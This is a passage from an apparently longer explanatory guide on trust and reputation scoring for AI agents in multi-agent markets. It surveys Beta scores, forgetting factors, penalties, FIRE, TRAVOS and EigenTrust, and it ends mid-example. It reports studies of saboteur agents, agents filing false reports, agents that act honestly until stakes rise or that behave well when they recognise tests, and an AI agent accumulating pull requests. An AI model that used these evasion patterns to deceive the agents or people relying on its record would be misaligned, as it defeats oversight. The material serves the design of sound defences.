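The resulting score estimates average quality, which differs from the chance of success. An agent that gets nine-tenths of every job right receives the same score as one that does nine jobs perfectly and fails the tenth completely. A should prefer the first agent if it can easily fix small errors, but the second if a single wrong total makes a batch useless. In that case, pass-or-fail entries would be more useful to A.

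Raising *w* for valuable jobs keeps many low-value ones from dominating the score. Suppose B's 18 good jobs were worth $10 each and its two bad jobs were worth $100 each. If A counts every $10 as one unit of weight, B has 18 good units and 20 bad ones, and its score falls from 0.86 to 0.48.

The weights also distort the measure of confidence. B now appears to have 38 jobs, and a single $5,000 job would count as 500. A can correct this by rescaling the weights to add up to the actual number of jobs, or by capping them, as *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does when it scales updates by how critical a task is.

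### Separate scores for separate tasks

Suppose that four of B's 20 batches were in foreign currencies and both failures were among those four. B's score is then 17/18, or 0.94, for domestic invoices and 3/6, or 0.50, for foreign ones. The combined score of 0.86 is too low for the first and much too high for the second.

Such differences are likely among language models. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked the seven models in their experiments separately for mathematics, programming and emotion classification, because the models' relative performance changed with the task.

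Jlassi and colleagues score each agent separately in each domain and never fall back on an overall average, so an agent with an excellent record in coding still starts at 0.5 in medicine. They tested the trust scores on synthetic data in which the sources differed in reliability from question to question, perhaps more neatly than real sources do. Using trust scores instead of giving every source a neutral 0.5 raised the share of cases the system could decide from 33% to 58%, and its accuracy on the cases it decided from 63% to 69%.

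Narrower categories leave fewer jobs in each. B's score for foreign invoices rests on four jobs and has a standard deviation of 0.19, as large as C's. If A also split the record by currency and by client, it would have to treat B as a new agent in almost every category. A sensible compromise is to use B's score in a related task as the starting value *a* for a new task, with a small weight so that a few direct observations can override it.

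### Moving averages

A moving average needs only the previous score and the latest outcome:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × latest outcome

With λ at 0.7 and a starting score of 0.5, C's two successes raise its score to 0.65 and then to about 0.76, almost the same as its Beta score. B's score depends on when its two failures happened. It is almost 1.00 if they were its first two jobs, because 18 successes followed, and 0.49 if they were its last two. B's Beta score is 0.86 in both cases.

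The two scores differ in how far one outcome can move them. After 20 jobs, the next outcome moves the Beta score about 4% of the way towards 0 or 1, and this share shrinks as the record grows. In this moving average, the share is always 30%. A moving average therefore follows changes quickly, but it keeps fluctuating however long the record gets, and it does not show whether an agent has done five jobs or five thousand.

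Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested several values of λ. Five language-model agents negotiated 20 times in a row, updating their trust in one another after each negotiation, while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. Honest agents ranked the saboteur below everybody else in 85% of assessments with λ at 0.5, 88% at 0.7 and 92% at 0.9. But the average gap between trust in honest agents and trust in the saboteur shrank from 0.33 to 0.30 and then to 0.21. With a higher λ, one odd negotiation changes the scores less, but the scores also stay closer together, which makes it harder to set a cut-off between them. The researchers recalculated the scores afterwards from the same negotiations, so the figures leave out any effect that different scores would have had on the agents' behaviour.

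### Counting failures more heavily

Many designs make trust slow to earn and quick to lose. In the Beta formula, A can do this by counting each failure *k* times:

(*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *ks* + 2)

With a fivefold penalty, B's score falls from 0.86 to 19/30, or 0.63. C has no failures, so it stays at 0.75 and overtakes B. B would need 14 more successful jobs in a row to match C's current score, and 51 to get back to 0.86. The penalty makes C, with only two jobs, look better than B, with 18 successes out of 20, largely because C has had few chances to fail.

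An honest agent that makes occasional random errors never fully recovers, because new errors keep arriving. Over many jobs, its score approaches the following values:

| True success rate | Ordinary Beta score | Score with a fivefold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The penalised score is no longer the chance that the next job will go well. It doesn't change the ranking of agents with equally long records, and requiring a penalised score of 0.70 from an established agent is the same as requiring a plain success rate of about 92%. The penalty mainly affects how fast a score reacts and how established agents compare with newcomers.

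Moving averages can have the same asymmetry if they use different rates for raising and lowering trust. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), which models partners who both cooperate and compete, typically uses a rate of 0.10 for building trust and 0.30 for losing it. In *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of simulated environments built on that model, trust takes roughly 60 steps of steady cooperation to approach its maximum and about 15 steps of steady defection to collapse. The 3:1 ratio comes from research on how people react to good and bad behaviour, which does not show that the ratio predicts software failures well.

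#### Escalating penalties

Under a fixed penalty, a persistent offender's score still levels off. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes this problem in simulations where agents could report one another for breaking rules. Some agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, so the system scored each agent on how reliable its reports were. With a threefold penalty, an agent whose reports are false half the time settles at a score of 0.25, and filing more reports at the same rate doesn't lower it.

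Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave each false report more weight than the last. The first counts as *k* failures, the second as 2*k*, the third as 3*k*, and so on. In 10 of 12 test settings, this version did better at removing rule-breakers while sparing compliant agents than one that counted true and false reports equally.

In a permanent record, though, the escalating rule would push down the scores of honest agents that make occasional mistakes. With *k* at 3, an honest agent that is right 90% of the time would score about 0.22 after 200 reports and 0.03 after 2,000. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too short for this to become a serious problem. Over longer periods, old failures would have to expire.

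Expelling an agent for a single mistake is worse. Ye and Steinhardt also tried removing any agent whose report failed a check. This removed honest agents that had made a mistake or that the checking program had misjudged, and in one setting it did worse than removing agents at random. Li and colleagues found that isolating agents after one failed check cut the completion rate for harmless tasks from 85.4% to 66.5%.

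#### Costly failures

The usual reason for a penalty is that failures cost more than successes earn. A can instead account for this when it decides whether to hire, and leave the score as an estimate of the chance of success. If a success earns $10 and a failure costs $50, hiring is profitable on average when the chance of success is above 50/60, or about 0.83. A would then hire B, whose ordinary score is 0.86, but not C, whose score is 0.75. If A applied the same threshold to the penalised scores, it would count the cost of failure twice and reject B too.

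The penalty should depend on what went wrong, and should be heavier for events that honest agents almost never cause. A forged receipt is strong evidence of dishonesty, even after 18 good jobs, while a wrong total is weak evidence because honest agents produce wrong totals too.

### Ability, intent and larger jobs

Suppose that contractor D also has 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones, so the formula gives both B and D 0.86. B misread currencies in its bad jobs, but D replaced a supplier's bank details with its own in both of its bad jobs. A could keep using B for domestic invoices and check its work on foreign ones, but A should stop giving D any access to payments.

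*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes an architecture for supervising groups of agents. The architecture distinguishes agents that go wrong because of made-up facts or missing context from those that disrupt deliberately, but it adjusts the same reputation score in both cases. An agent that reads only the score therefore can't tell which kind of behavior changed it.

More detailed measures of behaviour do not necessarily reveal intent either. Sarker and colleagues measured, among other things, how often an agent's vote against a deal was decisive. An honest agent turning down a bad offer and a saboteur blocking a good one can get the same value. In the runs where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored its counterparts on five such measures, voters often distrusted the wrong agents. When a distrusted agent made an offer that the voter could have accepted, that agent was the saboteur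 only 27% to 30% of the time. Most of the others were honest agents instructed to bargain hard.

The pattern of failures can help A distinguish inability from dishonesty. Errors caused by inability should cluster in difficult jobs, and dishonest failures in jobs where the agent gains from cheating and A is unlikely to check. A can also check whether the agent reported the problem itself and whether it benefited from the failure. A can count errors and rule violations separately, with a third count for failures it cannot explain.

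An agent that does well on small jobs may not do well on larger ones, because of either ability or intent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, will complete a 10-step job without error about 90% of the time, but a 100-step job only 37% of the time. A dishonest agent may also behave perfectly while the stakes are low. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had already built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

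Weighting by value would have made those small sales count for less, but it could not have shown how the men would behave with $135,805 at stake. A could give a contractor like B more valuable jobs in stages and keep a separate score for each range of values, though a patient cheat can still behave well until the last stage.

Checking an agent's current work may be more useful than even a record of comparable jobs. Zhang and colleagues had groups of ten agents answer competition mathematics problems and combined the answers in different ways. When all the agents were honest, none of the methods based only on past performance, including the Beta formula, beat an equal vote, which was right 59% of the time. A method that also examined each new answer was right 67% of the time. When up to three agents were malicious, that method was right 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the Beta formula.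 The gains were much smaller, or absent, on the other tasks.

### Arithmetic in code or in the model

A language model can read the record and assign a score directly, or it can classify the events and leave the calculation to ordinary code. Sarker and colleagues tried both. In their version of the Beta system, the model reads the transcript of a negotiation, counts good and bad events for each counterpart, and cites the rounds where they happened. Under its instructions, for example, going back on an earlier endorsement without explanation is a bad event, but refusing an offer is not. Code then computes the score, which the agent can read but not change. Each negotiation adds at most one unit of evidence, however long it runs.

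When the model chose its own criteria, the weights that agents reported giving them changed between consecutive negotiations in at least 97% of cases. On average, about 27% to 35% of the weight moved to different kinds of behaviour. Two scores of 0.7 from the same agent, one negotiation apart, may therefore not mean the same thing.

Models also respond to the order of events, which the basic Beta formula ignores. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), teams of language-model agents worked with a partner that failed on a set schedule. Most of the models stayed suspicious for longer after two failures close together than after two spread further apart, even though the second of the spread-out failures was more recent. This could be sensible, because failures close together may mean that the partner has changed. But they may also share a single cause, in which case they deserve less weight than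 two independent failures.

Code makes the calculation repeatable, but the score will still be wrong if the counts are wrong. Jlassi and colleagues use no language models in scoring and change trust only after an outside check has established who was right. Where A has to rely on a model's judgment, it should store the findings behind the score so that another agent can correct a wrong one and recalculate the score.

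## Old evidence and agents that change

Suppose contractor E does 100 jobs for agent A without a mistake and then starts failing every job. Its Beta score is 101/102, or 0.99, when the failures begin. If A hires only contractors that score at least 0.7, E will fail 43 jobs before A stops hiring it.

The score falls slowly because the Beta model is static (ElSalamouny, 2009) and gives a job from last year as much weight as one from this morning.

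### The forgetting factor

Jøsang and Ismail multiply both counts by a forgetting factor, λ, each time a new outcome arrives, and only then add the outcome:

new good count = λ × old good count + 1 if the job was good

new bad count = λ × old bad count + 1 if the job was bad

If λ is 1, A gives every job equal weight, and if λ is 0, A counts only the latest job. If λ is 0.9, the latest job has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the record holds at most ten jobs' worth of evidence, however long E works for A.

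E's 100 successes therefore give it a good count of almost exactly 10 and a score of 11/12, or 0.92. The first failure changes the counts to 9 good and 1 bad, for a score of 0.83. The second changes them to 8.1 and 1.9 (0.76), and the third to 7.29 and 2.71 (0.69). A stops hiring E after three failures instead of 43.

The drawback is that bad agents also recover quickly. An agent that has failed for a long time has a good count of 0, a bad count of 10 and a score of 0.08. Thirteen successes in a row raise its score above 0.7. E has failed only three times, so a single success would return its score to 0.71.

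The table shows the trade-off for other values of λ. The fall starts from 100 straight successes and the recovery from 100 straight failures.

| Forgetting factor | Most evidence held | Highest possible score | Failures to fall below 0.7 | Successes to climb above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | No limit | Approaches 1 | 43 | 235 |
| 0.99 | 100 jobs | 0.99 | 24 | 92 |
| 0.95 | 20 jobs | 0.95 | 7 | 25 |
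| 0.9 | 10 jobs | 0.92 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 5 jobs | 0.86 | 2 | 7 |

A short memory also limits how high an agent's score can go. If A requires a score of 0.99 for a bank transfer and λ is 0.9, no agent can qualify, even after a million perfect jobs.

Luck also affects the score more. An honest agent that succeeds 90% of the time has an average score of 0.83 with λ at 0.9. Two failures in a row, which occur about once every 110 jobs at that success rate, would take it from that average to below 0.7. The order of outcomes now matters too, as it does in a moving average. Contractor B scores 0.88 if its two failures came first and 0.73 if they came last.

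The best value of λ depends on how often agents change. If they rarely change, a long memory gives a more precise score. If they change every few jobs, even a ten-job memory mixes evidence about different versions. A usually doesn't know in advance how often they change, but it can replay its log with several values of λ and keep the one whose scores would have best predicted the outcomes.

### Late reports and long absences

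A record can be out of date because reports arrive late, because nobody has observed the agent recently, or because the agent itself has changed. A forgetting factor based on the number of jobs addresses only some of these causes.

A should weight a late report by the age of the job it describes. If A learns today that B failed a job five jobs ago, the failure should count as 0.9⁵, or 0.59, not 1. A also has to decide how much work to give B before it knows the results of earlier jobs. A cap on the total value of unfinished jobs limits how much B can cheat in the meantime. With a cap of $200 and jobs worth $10 each, B can cheat at most 20 times before A hears about the first.

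If A hasn't hired B for six months, no new outcome has triggered the multiplication, so B's score is still 0.86 with the same apparent confidence. To account for the gap, A can discount by calendar time instead. With a half-life of 30 days, B's counts fall from 18 and 2 to 4.5 and 0.5 after 60 days. Its score falls to 0.79, and the standard deviation roughly doubles, from 0.07 to 0.15.

This adjustment pulls every idle agent towards 0.5, including the bad ones. A cheat could rest for a year and then be treated like a stranger, without changing its name. Whether A should allow this depends on how likely the agent is to have changed in the meantime. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models sellers whose quality changes at random times, such as when they get new management or a new owner. After each change, the seller is as likely to be good as any other seller in the market.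 A buyer's estimate for an unobserved seller therefore drifts towards the market average, and it drifts faster when sellers change more often.

Suppose that 80% of contractors are good and each changes once every 100 days on average. A contractor that was good today has a 95% chance of being good in 30 days, and one that was bad has a 21% chance. As evidence ages, A's estimate should therefore move toward the market average of 80% rather than toward 50%. But a contractor that cheated deliberately and still has the same owner has probably not changed, so A should let evidence of dishonesty fade more slowly than evidence of ordinary mistakes.

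An expiry date is simpler. Evidence keeps its full weight until it expires, then no longer counts. SwarmScore, for instance, ignores everything older than 90 days. Agents can easily plan around such a rule because they know exactly when each failure will expire. If A counts only the last ten jobs, E still drops below 0.7 after three failures, but an agent with ten failures needs only eight successes to recover.

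Hood's limits apply to the time since the issuer calculated the score, not to the age of the evidence behind it, so a score calculated ten seconds ago can still be based entirely on jobs from last year.

### When the agent itself has changed

An operator can give B a new model, new instructions or new tools, or sell B to someone else, without changing B's name. If A knows about the change, it can keep part of the old evidence. If it keeps a fifth, B's counts become 3.6 and 0.4, and its score falls only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.77. But new results now affect the score more. Three failures would lower it to 0.51, compared with 0.76 if A had kept the full record.

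The evidence A should keep depends on what changed. If B gets a new model, its past accuracy becomes a poor guide, but the owner's honesty about earlier failures is still relevant. If the owner changes, B may total invoices as well as before, but the record contains no evidence about the new owner. In ERC-8004, the owner can sell an agent's identity token and the feedback stays attached to it, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation without doing any of the work. To reset only part of B's record, A needs each entry to list the model version, a hash of the instructions, the tools and the owner at the time of the job.

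A can only guess how large the reset should be unless it has seen enough earlier updates to compare agents' results before and after them. The reset also doesn't help when nobody announces the change.

A can look for unannounced changes by testing whether recent outcomes fit the older record. If E has not changed since its 100 successes, the Beta formula gives a chance of about 1 in 5,000 that its next two jobs both fail. A could therefore keep a long memory most of the time, but raise an alarm after two failures in a row and discard most of the old evidence. This works less well for an agent with a mixed record. B has about a 1 in 42 chance of failing twice in a row without having changed, so A would need to see more failures before drawing a conclusion.

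Alarms will sometimes be false, particularly if A watches thousands of agents or if one faulty data file causes several failures. A sensible response to an alarm is to retest the agent on jobs to which A already knows the answers. If an update has reduced E's true success rate to 70%, E has only a 3% chance of completing ten such jobs without an error. But A shouldn't demand a perfect result, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would make at least one error in 40% of these ten-job tests.

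Retests can also reach an agent that nobody will hire because of its bad record, whereas a forgetting factor based on jobs cannot. But retests can miss bad behaviour. If a gateway diverts one request in ten to a weaker model, there is a 35% chance that none of ten test jobs goes to that model. A dishonest agent can also behave well when it recognises a test, so test jobs should look like ordinary work.

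### Building a record in order to cheat

An owner can also plan the change by having the agent work honestly until its score is high, then cheat when the gain is large enough. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested this against five trust models in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random on half of their sales, and a third followed a planned strategy.

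A cheating seller took the payment and sent nothing. Honest sellers spent 75% of the price on the goods, so a dishonest sale earned four times the profit of an honest one. Buyers learned the outcome after 14 days and always reported it truthfully, which favoured the trust models.

In one strategy, sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, making enough honest sales to protect their scores. In another, they were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 while complaints were still on their way, and then opened new accounts. The table gives a cheating seller's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of each 1,000-day run.

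| Trust model | Random cheating | Cheating on large sales | Cheating before reports arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen: own experience only | 122% | 146% | 139% |
| Beta: everyone's reports | 63% | 126% | 59% |
| TRAVOS: own experience, then reports | 58% | 225% | 74% |
| Yu and Singh: own experience, then neighbours' reports | 82% | 200% | 270% |
| Basic Trunits: trust units as a deposit | 0% | 35% | 101% |

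Random cheating was the usual test for such models at the time, and it was less profitable than honesty under four of the five models. Cheating on large sales was more profitable than honesty under four of the five.

TRAVOS did worst on large sales. A TRAVOS buyer stops asking for other buyers' reports once it has enough experience of a seller, so each regular customer had to discover a seller's cheating for itself. A's long history with B can become outdated like any other evidence, so A should still listen to recent warnings about B.

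Basic Trunits did best on large sales because it links trust to the amount at stake. To make a sale, a seller must set aside trust units in proportion to the price. It gets them back with a bonus if the buyer is satisfied and loses them otherwise. The same units can't cover two sales at once, which should also limit how much a seller can cheat before reports arrive. In that test, however, cheats kept opening new accounts, each of which came with free units. A long-established seller can also accumulate more units than its honest business needs and cheat with the surplus.

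The Beta model resisted the strategy based on delay, even though it has no deposit. Buyers had already found reliable sellers through one another's reports and preferred them to the cheats' new accounts. That protection depends on honest reports and on good sellers being easy to find.

Kerr and Cohen took each figure from one run, but found that results varied little between runs. They did not try to optimise the lengths of the honest and dishonest periods, so a careful cheat might do better. Keeping the trust model secret would not help buyers much. Cheats who did not know which model the buyers used, but ran several strategies at once from separate accounts, earned at least 2.9 times as much as honest sellers under every model.

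Reporting delay may be a bigger problem with software, because an agent can complete many jobs before the first complaint. If B completes 100 jobs an hour and its clients check the results a day later, B can cheat 2,400 times before any client notices.

None of the models included a way to stop a seller from cheating when it was about to leave the market. Such a seller no longer needs a good score and can cheat as much as buyers allow. An operator planning to retire an agent is in the same position. Because A may not know which job will be B's last, it has to limit what it could lose on any of them.

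#### Alternating good and bad conduct

An agent can also keep cheating without leaving. With λ at 0.9 and a threshold of 0.7, E can cheat on every fifth job forever, and its score will never fall below 0.71. The score is accurate, since E succeeds 80% of the time, but E can choose to fail the most valuable jobs.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) prove that a cheat can always find a cycle of good and bad conduct that exploits FIRE, Regret, Yu and Singh's model and probabilistic models indefinitely. In another model, AER, a cheat needs more good conduct in each cycle to regain the same level of trust, so no single fixed cycle works forever. To get the same protection, A would need to keep a permanent count of past betrayals alongside its fading counts of ordinary outcomes. That permanent count should include only clear dishonesty, or honest agents would find it harder and harder to recover from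 occasional errors.

#### A contribution history on GitHub

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, a developer at the security company Socket who maintains the PouchDB database software. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the email, in which the agent said that another open-source project, OpenClaw, had accepted at least six of its pull requests (proposed code changes) and that it was looking for more projects to contribute to. Socket argued that agents able to submit huge numbers of pull requests could create the conditions for later attacks on important software.

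Socket warned that a project might later let a contributor who has made many small, useful fixes change its code directly. An honest newcomer would build up the same kind of history.

GitHub users had already found easier ways to look experienced. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) describes accounts that inflated their reputations by posting on issues and pull requests that were already closed. An accepted code change is better evidence of experience because a maintainer has decided that the code is worth having, but it is little evidence of what the contributor would do with more access.

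A long list of accepted changes used to be hard to fake because writing them would take a person many evenings. Agents can do the work much faster, so a long list is now weaker evidence of commitment. Requiring the history to cover a minimum period would slow a cheat down, but an owner can leave an account to age with almost no effort. It is safer for maintainers to review a trusted contributor's first large change as carefully as a stranger's.

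### Why reputations fade

Economists have studied whether the prospect of losing a good reputation can keep a seller honest indefinitely. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, consider a long-lived player (here, a seller) who deals with a series of others (buyers) who each play once. In their example, the seller earns 2 per round if buyers trust it and it is honest, and 3 if they trust it and it cheats. If they don't trust it, it earns 0 by being honest and 1 by cheating. If they play only one round, the seller earns more by cheating either way, so buyers don't trust it and it earns 1.

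Now suppose buyers think there is a small chance that the seller is a committed type that is always honest. They see only a noisy signal of what it did, such as a result that is usually good after honest work and sometimes good after cheating. Fudenberg and Levine showed earlier that a very patient seller that isn't the honest type can then expect to average almost 2 per round, measured from the start of the game, because buyers think it might be honest.

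Cripps and colleagues prove that this can't last. If the seller is not the committed type, buyers almost certainly learn that eventually, and the reputation disappears.

To see why, suppose that the ordinary seller always behaved honestly. Buyers would then expect the same conduct from both types, so they couldn't use a bad result to work out which type they faced. Bad results therefore wouldn't hurt the seller, and it would start to cheat. In equilibrium, the ordinary seller must cheat some of the time, and over many rounds buyers learn from its results that it is the ordinary type.

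A well-established reputation also reduces the penalty for cheating. Once buyers are nearly certain about a seller, one bad result barely changes their minds. Likewise, under the Beta formula, a failure after 1,000 good jobs lowers the score only from 0.999 to 0.998. Repeated lapses, however, eventually reveal the seller's type.

The proof depends on imperfect monitoring. If buyers could see exactly what the seller did, a single dishonest act would expose the seller, and the threat of exposure could keep it honest permanently. More reliable checks of each job can therefore sustain honesty, which a better averaging formula cannot do. The result applies to the long run and includes no estimate of how long that is, so a reputation could still last longer than a particular agent stays in use.

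Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a continuing source of uncertainty, such as a seller whose type can change. Buyers then never become so certain that they ignore new results. A forgetting factor has a similar effect on A's scores. With λ at 0.9, an agent with the highest possible score loses 0.08 after a failure, whether it has done 100 jobs or 100,000.

### Which records to delete

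Deleting old records changes agents' incentives. *Limited Records and Reputation*, by Liu and Skrzypacz, studies buyers who see only a seller's last few actions. It finds that a dishonest seller can behave well until its last betrayal drops out of view, and then cheat again. Buyers who can still see the betrayal know the seller is dishonest, but may trust it anyway because the seller gains more by waiting to cheat until its record is clean. It then cheats a later buyer who sees no warning, so a clean short record may be the most dangerous kind to rely on.

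Keeping every record can be worse for the market as a whole. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, every good contractor eventually turns bad for a while and fails a job. Suppose a job costs a contractor $10 to do, and is worth $15 to the client if the contractor is good and nothing if it is bad. If 60% of contractors are good, a job by a randomly chosen one is worth $9 on average. After a contractor fails, clients' estimate of the chance that it is good drifts back towards 60% but never rises above that, so nobody will pay enough to hire it again. With permanent records, every good contractor is eventually excluded, and trade stops.

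Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo propose keeping records of failures for a long time but deleting records of successes quickly. The lasting failure records keep most bad contractors out of the group with no record. Deleting successes returns good contractors to that group, which raises its average quality. If 70% of contractors without a record are good, a job by one of them is worth $10.50 on average, and clients will risk hiring them. When the average quality in the market is already high enough, many other policies work too.

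This advice is far from settled. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo cite a 2015 model of credit markets by Elul and Gottardi that recommends the opposite, forgetting defaults and remembering repayments forever. That model is about how records affect borrowers' effort, while Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo focus mainly on how trade reveals which sellers are currently good. Their results also hold when sellers can choose how hard to work, but under a narrower range of conditions.

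Their advice is also meant for whoever runs the records, since an individual client like A would rather see every record and decide for itself how much to discount the old ones. A client that tries a contractor with an old failure takes all the risk, while every later client benefits from the result. A platform could pay for the trial job itself and get the same information without hiding any records.

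## Using reports from other agents

Agent A has seen contractor C do only two jobs and would need to see 18 more to judge C as well as it can judge B. A market may contain hundreds of contractors, and testing 200 of them on 20 jobs each would take 4,000 jobs. If 50 clients shared their results, each would need to assign only 80.

Sharing also spreads warnings faster, because each client no longer has to discover a cheat for itself.

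### What can go wrong with a report

Suppose another client, R, reports that C did 9 jobs well and 1 badly. The simplest thing A can do is add R's counts to its own. That makes 11 good jobs and 1 bad one, and raises C's Beta score from 0.75 to 12/14, or 0.86. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) lists the conditions under which this is as good as having seen the jobs directly: R must tell the truth, R and A must judge jobs in the same way, C must behave the same towards both, and reports from different raters must be independent.

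A rater may lie by submitting false praise to raise another agent's score (ballot stuffing) or false criticism to lower it (badmouthing). Teacy and colleagues expect raters to overstate the record of an agent they cooperate with and to understate that of a competitor. Raters can also collude by praising one another regardless of the quality of their work.

An honest R may have different standards from A's. It may accept a batch with two wrong totals that A would reject. C may also work harder for R, a large client, than it would for A.

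Several reports can also come from one source. Suppose C fails a job for R, R tells two other clients, and all three report the failure to A. If A counts the failure three times, C's score falls to 0.43 instead of 0.60. Language-model agents that gossip can easily cause this, because they often leave out the source when they repeat a story. A can avoid most double counting by accepting only first-hand outcomes and asking for an identifier for each job.

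### The four sources in FIRE

*An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents FIRE, a trust model that combines four kinds of evidence and is designed for markets where any one of them may be missing.

| Source | What A uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction trust | Its own past dealings with C | Nothing on strangers |
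| Role-based trust | Rules from A's owner, such as "trust agents with the same owner" | Someone must write the rules for each market |
| Witness reputation | Ratings that A collects from C's other clients | Witnesses may be hard to find |
| Certified reputation | Signed references that C collects and shows to A | C chooses which ones to show |

To find witnesses, A asks a few agents it knows. Each agent either sends its own ratings of C or names other agents that might have some. A stops after a set number of referrals. A doesn't have to search for references, because C provides them.

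FIRE calculates a trust value from −1 to 1 for each source, giving recent ratings more weight. Each value also has a reliability from 0 to 1, which rises with the amount of recent evidence and falls when the ratings disagree. The overall score is an average in which each source has this weight:

weight = importance set by A's owner × reliability

Suppose A's own experience of C gives a value of 0.8 with a reliability of 0.3, witnesses give 0.2 with a reliability of 0.6, and C's references give 0.9 with a reliability of 0.5. No role rule applies. C scores 0.58 if all the sources are equally important, and 0.51 if A's owner halves the importance of references.

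In a simulation with 100 service providers and 500 consumers, consumers who used references did better after five interactions than those who relied only on their own experience did after more than 100. But Huynh and colleagues deliberately assumed that every agent told the truth, and left lying to future work. The result shows how useful honest references are, but not how consumers would fare if providers could get false ones.

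### How TRAVOS discounts a rater

To decide whether it needs reports, an agent using TRAVOS calculates the probability that the true success rate is within a chosen margin of the score from its own record. With a margin of 0.1, this probability is 86% for B but only 34% for C. If A requires 80%, it will ask other agents about C and rely on its own record for B.

A then checks how accurate R's similar reports have been. TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, for example five of equal width. R's report of 9 good jobs and 1 bad one gives a score of 0.83, which is in the top bin. A looks up the other agents it hired after R gave them a top-bin report, and counts how many of those jobs went well. If 18 out of 20 did, the Beta curve for these outcomes has 82% of its area in the top bin, so TRAVOS puts R's accuracy at 0.82.

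A uses this accuracy to move the report towards complete ignorance, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289:

adjusted mean = 0.5 + accuracy × (reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted deviation = 0.289 + accuracy × (reported deviation − 0.289)

Finally, A converts the result back into counts and adds them to its own.

| Outcomes after R's similar reports | R's accuracy | What "9 good, 1 bad" counts as |
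|---|---|---|
| 18 good, 2 bad | 0.82 | 5.5 good, 0.9 bad |
| No history | 0.20 | 0.6 good, 0.2 bad |
| 5 good, 5 bad | 0.01 | Almost nothing |

Adjusting the deviation limits the effect of exaggeration. If the R in the first row claimed 900 good jobs and 100 bad ones, A would count them as about 37 jobs. The same claim from a stranger would count as about 1.5. A hundred strangers could still outweigh A's two jobs with C, so limiting false identities is still necessary.

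Because A compares the reports with its own results, TRAVOS also discounts honest raters whose standards differ from A's. Suppose R is so strict that agents it scores at 0.5 succeed 90% of the time for A. R's reports would be very useful if A translated them, but TRAVOS gives them an accuracy near zero. The same is true of a liar who always reports the opposite of what it saw.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS with 20 raters and 101 service providers whose success rates ranged from 0 to 1. They compared it with a version of the Beta system that ignores reports far from the average. This filtering works only if most raters are honest. When half or all of the raters lied, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the filtered Beta system, and it improved as it gained experience with each rater. When all of them lied, both systems did worse than giving every provider a score of 0.5. Random errors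 tend to cancel out, so the filtered Beta system did slightly better when every rater was honest but imprecise and TRAVOS had fewer than ten past interactions with each.

When half the raters lied, adding their reports to the consumer's own experience temporarily made its estimates worse, even with ten past interactions with each rater. The effect disappeared at 20 interactions, but A will rarely have that much history with a rater in an open market. TRAVOS also assumes that agents don't change, so R could report honestly on 20 ordinary contractors and then lie about the one it has a stake in.

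### EigenTrust

EigenTrust weights each rater's opinion by that rater's own reputation, so A does not need to know every rater. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were supplying fake files.

For every other agent, each agent first subtracts its number of bad experiences from its number of good ones and replaces negative results with zero. It then divides each result by the total, so that its ratings add up to 1. A's results are 16 for B and 2 for C, so it gives 0.89 of its trust to B and 0.11 to C.

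This normalisation stops a rater from gaining influence by submitting enormous ratings, because every rater has the same total to give. It also loses information. An agent that has repeatedly failed A gets 0, the same as an agent A has never dealt with. If A gives two agents equal ratings, nobody can tell whether A found both excellent or both mediocre.

The system then uses these ratings to update trust scores in rounds. An agent's new score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's current score. This can be pictured as a walker who moves from agent to agent, choosing each next step in proportion to the current agent's ratings. An agent's score is the share of time the walker spends at that agent.

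A group of agents that rate only one another would trap the walker. EigenTrust therefore returns a fixed share of all trust, *a*, to a set of pre-trusted agents in every round. The final scores satisfy

**t** = (1 − *a*) **C**ᵀ **t** + *a* **p**

Here **t** is the list of scores and **C** is the table of normalised ratings, with one row per rater. The raised T means the calculation adds up the ratings each agent receives instead of those it gives. The list **p** divides the returned share among the pre-trusted agents and gives everyone else zero. If an agent has no positive ratings to give, the calculation divides its trust in the same way.

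In a simulated network of 1,000 agents, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. The scores of all agents always add up to 1, so they rank agents but don't estimate how likely each is to succeed. Agent A therefore could not compare a score with the 0.7 it requires of a contractor.

#### A worked example

Suppose P is the only pre-trusted agent. It gives 0.9 of its trust to B and 0.1 to X, perhaps because X once did a small job well. B rates only P. X and Y are colluding and rate only each other.

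With *a* at 0.2, the four scores must satisfy:

P = 0.8 × B + 0.2

B = 0.8 × 0.9 × P

X = 0.8 × (0.1 × P + Y)

Y = 0.8 × X

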